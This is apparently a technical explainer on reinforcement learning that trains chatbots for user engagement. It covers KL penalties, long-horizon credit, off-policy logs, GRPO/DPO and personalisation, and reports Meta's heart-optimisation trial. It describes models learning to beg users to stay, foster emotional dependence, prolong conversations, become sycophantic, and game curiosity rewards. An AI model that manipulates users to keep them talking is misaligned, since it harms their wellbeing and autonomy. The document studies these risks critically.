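At $\beta = 0.1$, a model that always asked a question would get a reward of 0.75 minus a penalty of 0.16. The resulting 0.59 is less than the 0.63 it would get by not changing. The model does best by asking about half the time. At $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty has little effect, and a difference of 15 percentage points is enough to make the model almost stop giving the plain reply.

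The KL penalty depends on how likely the reference model was to write a reply, not on whether the reply is good for the user. Suppose the reference model begs the user to stay in one reply out of a thousand, and that the user stays 95% of the time after begging and 60% of the time after any other reply. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy begs in 3% of replies, and at $\beta = 0.05$ it begs in 52%. Gibberish is far less likely than begging under the reference model, so a modest penalty is enough to keep it out. But human writing contains plenty of flattery and pleading, so a model trained on it can produce both fluently, and the penalty is much less effective at preventing them.

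Training runs usually stop well before they reach this ideal policy, which gives some extra protection. But the reference model may also change during training. Nie and colleagues at Meta used a moving average of the initial and intermediate versions of the model as the reference, so it shifted along with the policy.

### Credit for later turns

The examples above reward a reply for the chance of one more message. A company could instead reward each reply for all the messages that come after it. If the user has the same chance $p$ of continuing after every reply, the expected number of further messages is

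$$p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.95 adds only 0.05 to the expected reward of a model rewarded for the next message, but it raises the expected number of further messages over the whole conversation from 9 to 19.

Rewarding the whole conversation instead of the next message changes which replies get the most credit. Suppose a cliffhanger raises the chance that the user sends another message from 0.90 to 0.95, after which the chance returns to 0.90. The expected number of further messages rises by 0.5, from 9 to 9.5. Another reply persuades the user that nobody else understands her, which keeps the chance at 0.95 for the rest of the conversation. The expected number then rises by 10, from 9 to 19. A reward for the next message gives the two replies equal credit, while a reward for the whole conversation gives the second one 20 times as much. Rewarding the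 whole conversation therefore favours replies that change the user herself, including her mood, her beliefs and her attachment to the chatbot, much more strongly.

The discount $\gamma$ sets how strong this incentive is. If each later message counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the lasting change is worth about 7 times as much as the cliffhanger. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next message counts. Even then, training will favour a reply that makes the user dependent if it also makes her next message more likely, but without giving extra credit for the dependence.

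A longer horizon can also reward replies whose benefit comes later. Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, compared short and long horizons using 3.4 million conversations between players of an online game and its characters. They trained one model to imitate the players, including when players left the conversation, and rewarded a second model for keeping this simulated user talking. The reward at each turn was 1 minus the simulated user's chance of ending the conversation. Conversations were limited to ten exchanges.

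| Training | Exchanges with the simulated user | Exchanges with people | Engagingness rated by people (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.91 | 4.53 | 2.79 |
| Reward for the next turn | 4.11 | 4.60 | 2.72 |
| Reward that includes later turns | 5.23 | 4.95 | 2.77 |

The long horizon produced longer conversations with both the simulated user and real people, but the people did not find them more engaging. Only five people took part, each having 20 conversations with each model, so small differences in the ratings mean little. The increase in length was much smaller with people than with the simulated user, which suggests that the model had partly adapted to the simulated user specifically.

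One of the published conversations begins with the player wishing that the world would blow up. The model trained on the next turn joked about watching the fireworks together, which gave a 14% chance that the simulated user would leave. The long-horizon model asked whether something awful had happened and offered to help. The immediate risk was higher, at 22%, but the player went on to talk about work and was still chatting after the joking model's conversation had ended. In this one hand-picked example, the reply that kept the player talking longer was also the kinder one. Peng and colleagues warn that a model can also prolong conversations by repeating meaningless questions or refusing to let people go.

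Long horizons are harder to train on because a live or simulated user has to answer every new reply during training. Live users respond slowly and can be harmed by bad experiments, while a simulated user has weaknesses that the policy can exploit. Nie and colleagues avoided both problems by taking a fixed piece of a logged conversation and training only the final reply.

### The trouble with old logs

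Logs record how users reacted to an older model, and a new model will write different replies. The standard correction, which *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) applies to chatbots, is to reweight the logged outcomes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[S] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,S\right]$$

$S$ is the outcome, such as whether the user continued, and the fraction is the new model's probability of giving that reply divided by the old model's. Suppose the old model ended 20% of its replies with a question and the new one will end 80% that way. Each logged reply that ends with a question then gets a weight of 4, and every other reply gets a weight of 1/4. If users continue after 75% of the replies with a question and 60% of the others, the estimate for the new model is 72%, which is its true continuation rate.

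Reweighting the logged replies works when there are two kinds of reply and both appear often in the logs. Real replies are long, and a reply's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens. If each of 50 tokens is 1.2 times as likely under the new model, the reply gets a weight of about 9,100, so a handful of conversations can decide the result. If the old model never wrote a certain reply, reweighting the logs can't show how users would have responded to it.

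Jaques and colleagues explain that an algorithm's estimates of the value of such replies can be arbitrarily wrong. Because the algorithm looks for the highest estimated value, it tends to choose replies whose value it has overestimated. Trying these replies on users would soon correct the errors, but an algorithm that learns only from a fixed log can't do that.

PPO avoids part of this problem because the current model writes new replies at every step. However, the reward model, rather than users, scores these replies. It learned from users' reactions to the older model's replies, so its scores become less reliable as the current model's replies become less like those in the logs.

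Two papers on shopping and recommendation systems offer some evidence of how much this matters, though they measure clicks rather than conversation. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day A/B test, updating the model daily with fresh clicks raised the share of suggestions that people clicked. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that training a recommender improved some of its reward-model scores, but its two main engagement measures rose by only 0.09% and 0.14%, too little to distinguish from chance. A version that limited updates to cases where the reward model seemed reliable gained 0.43% and 0.35%. The two versions were tested in different weeks against different controls, so the results don't prove that the second method is better, but the first test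 does show that a higher reward score may not produce a measurable gain in engagement.

### Training on people's reactions

The first serious attempts to train a chatbot's weights on signals from real conversations came before PPO was common for language models. In 2019 and 2020, Jaques and colleagues trained entirely on logs from more than 40 chatbots. They used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible next token (20,000 of them here) and favours the token with the highest estimate. To keep the model from favouring tokens whose reward it had overestimated, they added a KL penalty for diverging from an ordinary language model. They also calculated each estimate several times with random parts of the network switched off, and kept the lowest.

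Besides conversation length, the rewards in the first of these studies included positive sentiment in the user's messages, laughter (counted as how often "ha" appeared) and the number of words the user typed. People rated the bots from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The bot trained on conversation length alone got a total of 13.6 and the one trained on the user's sentiment got 15.4, though the margins of error overlap.

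In the second study, 80 people rated the bots. The KL penalty helped, as bots trained with it scored 12.2 and 11.3 in total, compared with 8.7 for plain Q-learning. But the original language model, before any reinforcement learning, scored 16.0. The trained bots drew more positive sentiment and laughter from people than that model did, yet people rated them worse and voted for their replies less often. Jaques and colleagues noticed that the trained bots repeated themselves more, and suspected that they had settled on a narrow set of conversations that had earned high rewards in a small dataset. Modern models are much stronger and large companies have far more data, but this is direct evidence that a chatbot can get better at drawing pleased reactions while people's opinion of it falls.

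Few published studies apply PPO itself to social signals, and most are small. *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) describes training a reward model on Reddit replies and then using PPO, and reports gains in humour and engagement. *KARMA* (2026), a fuller paper by the same researchers, states that the other paper contains no empirical evaluation, so only the results in *KARMA* are worth relying on.

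Scott and Roberts trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict whether a comment's score (its karma) reached at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. It classified 71% of unseen comments correctly. They then used it to train six models with PPO, with a KL coefficient of 0.5. One version of the training used prompts from ordinary chat data, and the other used prompts from Reddit.

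Scores on a humour test rose slightly for all six models, from a range of 0.489 to 0.512 before training to a range of 0.500 to 0.528 after training on the ordinary chat prompts. Both ranges are close to what guessing would earn if the test has equal numbers of jokes and non-jokes. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, all six did worse after training on the same prompts. Their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so general forgetting probably doesn't explain the decline. Because the chat data contained no Reddit text, Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself works against accuracy. That seems plausible, but by their own figures three of the six models became more truthful after training on Reddit prompts, so their claim that accuracy fell in every condition is wrong.

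They also gave the reward model the name of the Reddit community and the time of posting. This improved its karma predictions, but one of the two models trained with this reward model became more toxic and more sycophantic than it was before any training. The reward model could probably predict popularity from the community without assessing the reply, as Meta's could from the kind of chat. Karma is also a different signal from continuation, since it comes from onlookers rather than the person in the conversation.

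*RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used PPO to train a chatbot that recommends films. It reported a gain in satisfaction, but it simulated both the users and the engagement times, so the gain is weak evidence about real people. *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) also used PPO and simulated users, but rewarded the model for working out each user's profile and fitting its replies to that profile.

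### GRPO, GSPO, DPO and KTO

Recent systems trained on engagement often replace PPO with one of several simpler relatives:

| Method | What it trains on | What it compares a reply with |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | New replies with reward scores | The value network's estimate |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) | Several new replies to the same message, with reward scores | The group's average score |
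| GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) | The same as GRPO | The group's average score, with the clip applied to whole replies |
| DPO (direct preference optimisation) | Pairs of replies, one marked as better | The other reply in the pair |
| KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation) | Single replies marked good or bad | A baseline for the batch |

GRPO removes the value network, which in PPO is often about as large as the chatbot. The model writes a group of replies to the same message, and each reply's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The four replies to the complaint about work scored 0.81, 0.77, 0.62 and 0.30, so their advantages are 0.92, 0.72, −0.02 and −1.62. Every token in a reply gets that reply's advantage. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) gives the GRPO objective, which keeps PPO's ratio and clip but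 subtracts the KL penalty as a separate term rather than from each token's reward.

Comparing replies to the same message suits engagement data, because anything that made the conversation likely to continue regardless of the reply cancels out. But dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences. If the four scores were 0.601, 0.600, 0.599 and 0.598, the best reply would still get an advantage of 1.34, even though the reward model scored them almost equally. Nie and colleagues chose messages whose replies had either low or widely differing scores, which makes this less of a problem.

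GRPO scores whole replies but clips individual tokens. GSPO addresses this mismatch by calculating one ratio for the entire reply and clipping that. In the game experiment by Peng and colleagues, GSPO reached 4.42 exchanges with the simulated user, compared with 4.11 for GRPO.

DPO needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the best policy, which implies that a reply's reward equals $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant that is the same for every reply to that message. The constant cancels when two replies are compared, so DPO can train the model directly on pairs:

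$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the better reply, $y_l$ is the worse one, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model increases the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model.

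Engagement logs rarely contain such pairs, except where a user regenerated a reply. KTO suits continuation labels better because it needs only a good or bad label for each reply. In their basic forms, both methods learn from a fixed set of replies, so the problem with old logs applies to them too.

*Online* DPO reduces the problem by having the current model write new pairs for a reward model to rank. Nie and colleagues used ordinary DPO for small, urgent fixes to safety and style, followed by online DPO. They later replaced online DPO with GRPO because GRPO gave better engagement in A/B tests. They add that other choices can matter more than the algorithm, including whether the logged conversations come from a model close to the current one. Even with millions of users, they consider it an open question how best to use signals such as continuation in reinforcement learning.

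## How can the trained policy be fitted to one person?

PPO, as described above, produces one model for all users. In the example with jokes and questions, fitting the style to each group raised the continuation rate from 68% to 77%. One person produces far too little data for a company to get this gain by repeating the full training for each user, so practical designs learn most things from all users' data and keep only a small part specific to each user.

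### What one user's data can show

Suppose a user gets 50 replies a day. Users of Meta AI put a heart on about 0.1% of replies, and at that rate she leaves one heart every 20 days. In the same 20 days she produces about 1,000 continuation labels, though most carry little information. If she has two conversations a day and $K = 1$, 48 of each day's 50 labels are 1s, and only the other two mark where she left.

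Now suppose the company wants to learn a single thing about her, which is whether she prefers one style of reply to another. It has to use each style for roughly

$$n \approx \frac{4\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

replies, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are how often the signal occurs with each style. At that point the difference between the styles is twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), which is a common threshold for believing a result.

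| Effect of the better style | Replies needed in each style | Time at 50 replies a day |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance that a reply ends the conversation (4% to 2%) | 580 | 23 days |
| Cuts that chance by a quarter (4% to 3%) | 2,700 | 108 days |
| Doubles the rate of hearts (0.1% to 0.2%) | about 12,000 | about 16 months |

These are the times for one yes-or-no fact about a heavy user, and PPO adjusts billions of weights.

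Written corrections are a richer source. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of the messages contained praise, but 26.5% repeated a request with a correction or clarification. At that rate, someone who sent 50 messages a day would leave about 13 corrections. People probably correct a companion less often than an assistant helping them write code, so the rate may be lower on an app like Chai.

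### Four designs

| Design | Stored for each user | What training changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy that reads a profile | A text profile or past conversations | The shared language model | Longer prompts, which slow down replies |
| A reward model that reads the user's history | Her past choices between replies | The shared reward model | Scoring several replies to each message, or training a policy on the scores |
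| Separate weights for each user | An adapter, about 18 MB in one test | That user's adapter | Training, storing and loading every adapter |
| A small policy around a frozen model | Numerical estimates of her preferences | Only those estimates | A choice limited to behaviours that the designers listed |

The designs can overlap. For example, a company could use a personal reward model to train a policy that reads a profile.

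### A policy that reads a profile

Zhao and colleagues used PPO to train a model that writes the profile itself. In their method, RLPA, GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a fixed list of traits, such as tastes and goals, and reveals them gradually. At each turn, the model in training (a version of Qwen with 3 billion weights) produces a reply and its current guess at the list. One part of the reward compares the guess $\hat{P}$ with the true list $P$:

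$$R^{\text{profile}} = \frac{2\,|\hat{P} \cap P|}{|\hat{P}| + |P|}$$

If the user has five traits and the model lists four, three of which are correct, it scores 6/9, or 0.67. Another wrong guess lowers the score to 0.60, so the model gains nothing by listing traits at random.

The other part of the reward depends on the reply. GPT-4o-mini checks how well the reply fits the guessed profile and marks it 1 or 0 on each of five qualities, including relevance and engagement. RLPA multiplies the five marks, so a single 0 makes the product 0. The engagement mark is GPT-4o-mini's rating of the text and isn't based on anything a user did.

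Zhao and colleagues tested the model on ALOE, a benchmark of conversations with known user profiles. Its score rose from 8.0 before training to 73.4, compared with 45.3 for the same model trained with DPO. GPT-4o scored 74.6 when prompted to criticise its own replies, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75.8, although Zhao and colleagues claim in their abstract to surpass GPT-4o. So RLPA brought a small model almost level with the larger one that had simulated its users and graded its replies, which is useful if the company wants to run the small one.

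*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-weight Llama model. RLPA scored 75.8 and DPO 64.3. The gap shrank from 28 points to about 12, so the choice of base model evidently matters a lot.

RLPA rewards the model for knowing the user. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, instead rewarded it for finding out more. In their method, known as CURIO, an AI teacher talks to a simulated student who prefers one of two learning styles. A separate, fixed model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each style. After each turn the teacher earns

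$$r_t = p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$$

where $u^*$ is the student's true style and $p_t(u^*)$ is the probability that the fixed model gave it before the turn. If the teacher asks how the student likes to learn, and the answer raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the teacher earns 0.4. This comes on top of the usual reward for a good conversation.

With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, CURIO's conversations beat those of a teacher trained without the extra reward in 75% of comparisons on personalisation, but lost 60% of comparisons on general quality. A version that rewarded the increase in the logarithm of the probability did better overall, winning 74% of comparisons on personalisation and 57.5% on quality.

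Two of the other rewards that Wan and colleagues tried went wrong in ways that matter for engagement training. One rewarded the teacher at every turn for how accurate the estimate was, rather than how much it had improved. Once the fixed model was 90% sure of the right style, the teacher could get another 0.4 for every further turn, and it learned to prolong conversations. With the formula above, the rewards for a whole conversation add up to the final probability minus the initial one, however long the conversation lasts.

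The other faulty reward increased with certainty, whether or not the estimate was right. The teacher then tended to steer students towards one style. In one example, it insisted on hands-on activities with a student who had asked for stories. Rewarding accuracy fixed this, but measuring accuracy requires the correct answer, which is available in a simulation but usually not from a real user.

Jin, Xu and colleagues used real conversations from WildChat. Their method, RLHI, summarises each user's history in a short text called a persona, which the model reads in training and can also read when it answers. They trained Llama, a model with 8 billion weights, in two ways. In the first, Llama rewrites an unsatisfactory reply using the user's correction, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite. In the second, Llama writes 64 replies to a message, a reward model scores them using the persona, and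 DPO trains Llama on the best and worst. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the team had first replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's, so some of the users' corrections may not quite match the replies that Llama rewrote.

OpenAI's o3 compared each version's replies with ChatGPT's original replies to held-out users. The figures below are for models that answered without access to the persona.

| Training | Wins on fit to the user | Wins overall |
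|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 32.5% |
| Rewards that ignore the user | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Rewards based on the persona | 61.0% | 51.3% |
| Rewrites based on corrections | 54.6% | 52.0% |

Rewards based on the persona raised the overall win rate by 18.8 points, compared with 15.4 for rewards that ignored the user. Even for fit to the user, the impersonal rewards achieved well over half of the gain. In a small human study, ten people preferred the RLHI models' replies to the original Llama's about 73% of the time. The reported results don't include a human comparison with the impersonal version, so it is unclear how much of this preference was due to personalisation.

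### A reward model that reads the user's history

Chai's reward model gives the same text the same score for everyone. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents one whose scores depend on the user. The model reads a sample of the user's past choices between pairs of replies, along with any preferences she has stated. It then describes what she seems to want in the current situation, turns this description into a weighted list of criteria, and scores each candidate reply against it. The criteria can change with the message, since a user might want short answers while driving and expressive ones at home.

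The training data came from real people who had compared replies in two public projects, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The test was to predict which of two replies a given person had chosen, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for models with 8 billion weights:

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model trained on everyone's choices | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Three earlier personalised models | 57–58% | 57–58% |
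| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging many scores | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM beat the ordinary model, but the three earlier personalised models did much worse than the ordinary one. Splitting the data by user evidently hurt them more than the personal information helped. Researchers had filtered both datasets to keep the cases where personal taste mattered most, so the benefit on ordinary traffic is probably smaller. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also used P-GenRM to train chat models with DPO and GRPO, and report that a model with 8 billion weights outperformed models with 70 billion. The users' choices were stated preferences, and nobody measured whether users talked for longer or came back.

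### Separate weights for each user

An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that changes how a frozen language model behaves. A company can train one for each user and load it when that user sends a message. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method, OPPU, on tasks such as writing a news headline in a particular author's style. The test used 200 real authors, with an average of 68 past examples each, and measured how many words the output shared with the author's own headline.

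OPPU, which trains a separate adapter for each author, scored 0.178 on this measure. The model scored at most 0.167 when its prompt included a few of the author's past headlines, and 0.164 with a single adapter trained on all the authors. The separate adapters therefore helped, but not by much. They were trained to imitate text that the person had written. A companion app has no such examples, because its users don't write the replies they would like to receive.

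Each adapter took up about 18 MB, so a million users would need about 18 terabytes. A large company could easily store that, but it would also have to retrain the adapters as people changed and load the right one for each message.

Du and colleagues propose FleetPilot, a method that needs less compute and doesn't train any weights. It runs the frozen model on one of the user's past texts twice, once with her own history in the prompt and once with somebody else's. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two runs becomes a *steering vector*. When she sends a new message, FleetPilot adds the most relevant vectors to the model's activity as it writes. The vectors take up less than 1 MB per user. FleetPilot scored 0.182 on headlines.

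### A small policy around a frozen model

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models*, left the language model alone and learned only which instructions to give it. Their system, FABLE, keeps a separate policy for each user. Before every task, the policy chooses how much of the conversation to use, whether to check facts or ask for missing information, and whether to answer directly, concisely or with guidance. In the main experiment this gave 18 combinations, each of which adds a fixed instruction to the prompt. FABLE predicts the user's feedback $y$ on combination $a$ in situation $c$ as

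$$\mathbb{E}[y] = b(c,a) + \phi(c,a)^\top\theta - \lambda\,\text{cost}(c,a)$$

Here $b$ is a fixed score for how well the combination usually works, and the last term lowers the score of actions that use more resources. The list $\phi$ contains the combination's features, such as "asks for missing information", and $\theta$ holds this user's weight for each feature. FABLE learns only $\theta$. If the user dislikes being asked questions, a single bad reaction lowers the predicted score of every combination that includes a question.

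FABLE learns by Thompson sampling, a method for *bandit* problems, in which a program gets feedback only on the action it chose. The program keeps a probability distribution over $\theta$, draws one value at random, and acts as if that value were correct. The draws vary widely for a new user, so the program tries many combinations. As feedback arrives, the draws become more alike and the program settles on what the user seems to prefer. FABLE removes forbidden actions before choosing, rather than relying on a penalty, because a random draw could outweigh even a large one.

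The experiment used customer-service tasks with simulated customers. Half of the cases called for brief answers and half for more explanation, and FABLE learned from 20 tasks before the test. Task success made up three quarters of the reward and the match with the preferred style one quarter, minus a small penalty. The style match rose from 0.435 with the frozen model alone to 0.717 with FABLE. Task success rose by 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

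Most of the improvement came from telling FABLE at the start which style the customer preferred. A version given this information but that never learned from feedback reached 0.693, while one with only the feedback reached 0.553. For a preference that people can easily state, asking them was much more effective than watching 20 reactions.

A companion app could let the same kind of policy choose between jokes and questions, with continuation labels as the feedback. But none of the systems covered here combines real engagement as the reward, PPO as the algorithm and a separate policy for each user. Chai and Meta used real engagement to improve models shared by all users. RLPA used PPO, but with simulated users and one shared policy, and FABLE learned separate policies with a bandit method and simulated customers. The risks of the full combination can therefore only be inferred from its parts.

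### New users and changing tastes

Most systems handle a new user by *pooling*, which means starting from what they know about other people and moving towards her own data as it accumulates. A simple version is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k\,p_{\text{all}} + n\,p_{\text{own}}}{k + n}$$

where $p_{\text{all}}$ is the average rate for all users, $p_{\text{own}}$ is her own rate over $n$ replies, and $k$ sets how much the average counts. Suppose that 68% of users continue after a joke, and $k = 100$. If a new user has continued after 10 of her first 20 jokes, the estimate for her is 65%. After 400 jokes at the same rate it is 54%, close to her own 50%.

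P-GenRM pools more selectively by sorting users into 50 groups with similar preferences. It can score a reply by combining several scores based on the user's own history with scores based on the histories of similar users. On PRISM, 16 scores based on the user's own history gave an accuracy of 66.7%, and adding scores based on eight similar users' histories raised it to 68.1%. With 16 similar users, accuracy fell to 64.6%, presumably because the additional people were less like the user. Using eight similar users without the user's own history gave 57.7%.

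A shared policy also benefits from a variety of users. Jin, Xu and colleagues found that RLHI did better when trained on data from 1,268 people than on the same amount of data from only ten. FABLE relies on the preferences each user states at the start instead of pooling data across users. It treats those preferences as evidence, which later feedback can overrule, because people can be wrong about what they like.

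Tastes also change. The company can give older data less weight, but this limits how precise its estimates can become. If each day's labels count for 10% less than the next day's, an estimate from 50 labels a day never becomes more precise than one from about 950 equally weighted labels. That is fewer than the 1,160 needed to detect that one style halves the chance of ending a conversation.

A system that stores a user profile has to decide which remarks should change it. A user who normally enjoys long conversations might write one evening, "Keep it short, I'm tired." Zhang, Li and colleagues built a system called CORE that can change the profile, wait for clearer evidence, or ignore the remark. They trained it with PPO, mainly rewarding it for choosing correctly among these options and for keeping the profile accurate. CORE scored 82.9 on ALOE, compared with RLPA's 75.8. It also retained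 known preferences better in test conversations with ambiguous remarks and social pressure. These were short constructed dialogues, so they can't show how accurate a profile would remain over a year of use.

Separate adapters are harder to keep up to date, because each change requires more training. Du and colleagues tested both methods on headlines from three successive periods. On their measure of shared words, OPPU scored 0.175 and FleetPilot 0.179 in the first period, and both fell to about 0.15 in the second. In the third, FleetPilot recovered to 0.178 but OPPU only to 0.156. The methods were almost level in the third period on the two other measures, so this is only weak evidence that steering copes better with change.

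### When the same action means different things

Pooling data from many users assumes that an action means roughly the same thing whoever performs it. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) illustrates the problem with a dog that wags its tail when dinner arrives and a cat that wags its tail because it has been given the wrong food. On a chatbot, one person might write long messages when she is enjoying herself and another when he is angry. If a company uses message length as the reward, it will serve the second person badly however much data it collects from him.

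*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for learning what each user's signals mean. It was designed for recommender systems, but it could also apply to a chatbot that chooses between kinds of reply. The program tries to infer from a user's reaction which item she saw. If the reaction gives no clue about the item, it probably doesn't express her opinion of that item.

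Suppose an app picks at random from ten kinds of reply, so each appears 10% of the time. When a certain user sends a voice message, the reply before it was a joke in 40% of cases. Her voice messages therefore seem to express a strong reaction to jokes. When she sends a short text, the reply before it was a joke in 11% of cases, so short texts are probably neutral. The inferred reward is

$$\hat{r} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } P(a \mid y, x) \le 2P(a \mid x) \\ -1/\alpha & \text{if it is higher and } y \text{ is known to be negative} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

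where $x$ is the user, $a$ is the kind of reply, $y$ is her reaction, and $\alpha$ is the share of negative reactions that the company can recognise as negative. The factor of 2 comes from an assumption that the user is indifferent more than half of the time. Under that assumption, a neutral reaction can at most double the probability of any kind of reply, so a larger increase must mean that she liked or disliked it.

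The program needs clearly negative signals, such as a complaint, to tell strong dislike from strong approval. An earlier version that recognised only "satisfied" and "not satisfied" sometimes maximised obviously negative reactions because they, like strong approval, were rare.

Maghakian and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 100 users and 100 possible reactions, where half of the users used the reactions to mean the opposite of what the other half meant. The program learned to tell the two groups apart and to tell good reactions from bad. They reported in an article for AIhub that it got as much positive feedback as Microsoft's existing system for recommending images, and less negative feedback. In a simulation based on reactions to Facebook news pages, it served different types of reader about equally well, while an earlier Facebook formula had favoured some over others.

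The method would fit conversation poorly. It assumes that a user's reaction depends only on who she is and how much she liked the item. But users tend to answer a question whether or not they liked it, and a good-night message tends to end the chat. The method also assumes that users are usually indifferent, but a companion's users may enjoy most of its replies.

### Do tastes differ enough to matter?

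Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, doubts that personalisation is worth much. In Latent Space's *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, an interviewer asked why Chai ranks its models for all users together, when some come for role-play and others for something like therapy. Beauchamp answered that people's preferences are "pretty correlated" and that "optimizing to a global works very, very well". He guessed that Spotify would keep over 85% of its users if it offered only its five most popular musicians. He added that Chai had considered predicting, for each message, which of several models a user would most enjoy, but that this was expensive and brought little improvement.

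His argument depends on the difference between liking an option less than other people do and ranking the options differently. Personalisation raises the average only when people rank the options differently. In the example with jokes and questions, it did so because questions worked better than jokes for 30% of users. If these users instead continued 60% of the time after a question and 65% after a joke, they would still like jokes less than other users do, but jokes would be the best choice for everyone and personalisation would gain nothing. As Beauchamp puts it, one person may rate something ten out of ten for humour and another seven, which gives a company little to work with.

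Some of the research supports him. Most of RLHI's improvement came from training that was not personalised, and three personalised reward models did worse than an ordinary one. Jin, Xu and colleagues also used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. It classed 84.5% as preferring a serious tone and 4.9% a casual one. Users were more divided on length, with 50% classed as preferring full answers and 36% short ones, so a single length setting would suit many people badly.

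Tastes may also differ more than Chai's experience suggests. Its users choose among characters that other users have created, so someone who wants a therapist and someone who wants a pirate have already chosen different characters before any model replies. The shared model also reads the recent conversation and can adapt to what the user writes without storing anything about them. Chai can only measure the preferences of people who use the app. Those who wanted something very different may have left in the first few days, which would make the remaining users' tastes more alike than the public's.

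## What happened when companies trained on engagement at scale?

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training chatbots to be more engaging, one about its general assistant and the other about its AI characters. Each describes a single model for all users, tested on live traffic, and gives figures for both the gains and the problems. Chai has said much less about its training since 2023.

### Hearts on Meta AI

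Han and colleagues trained Meta's assistant to earn more hearts. They first trained a reward model, a version of Llama with 8 billion weights, on 1 million logged replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Because hearts are rare, they added extra hearted replies until these made up 10% of the data. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the reward model scored the hearted one higher 85% of the time.

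Each label came from a separate conversation, so the reward model's training data didn't include a better and a worse reply to the same message. This mattered little on a public dataset of paired replies, where a reward model trained on single labelled replies was about 3% less accurate at picking the better reply than one trained on the pairs.

The reward model also predicted live results well. Han and colleagues used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the average scores and the hearts each version had earned in A/B tests. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on hearts, so the test couldn't show how reliable the score would be once a model was trained to raise it.

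They then trained the assistant, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. At each of about 10,000 steps, the model wrote four replies to a message, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty. This method is repeated best-of-N rather than PPO. Two other reward models, trained on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness kept a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied.

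| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts in the A/B test | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million messages. A gain of 28% means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100, so nearly all replies still got none. The margins of error are wide, from 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and from 1% to 19% for the moderate one. Han and colleagues calculated them as if every message came from a different person. But each user sends many messages, and some give hearts much more freely than others, so the true margins must be wider and the moderate version's gain could easily be chance.

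The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages have no fixed meaning. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of replies, so only the difference between two scores matters, and adding 10 to every score would change the percentages without changing anything else. The difference of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is easier to interpret. Under the formula used to train the helpfulness model, it means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate version the figure is about 52%, so helpfulness fell in both cases, but not dramatically.

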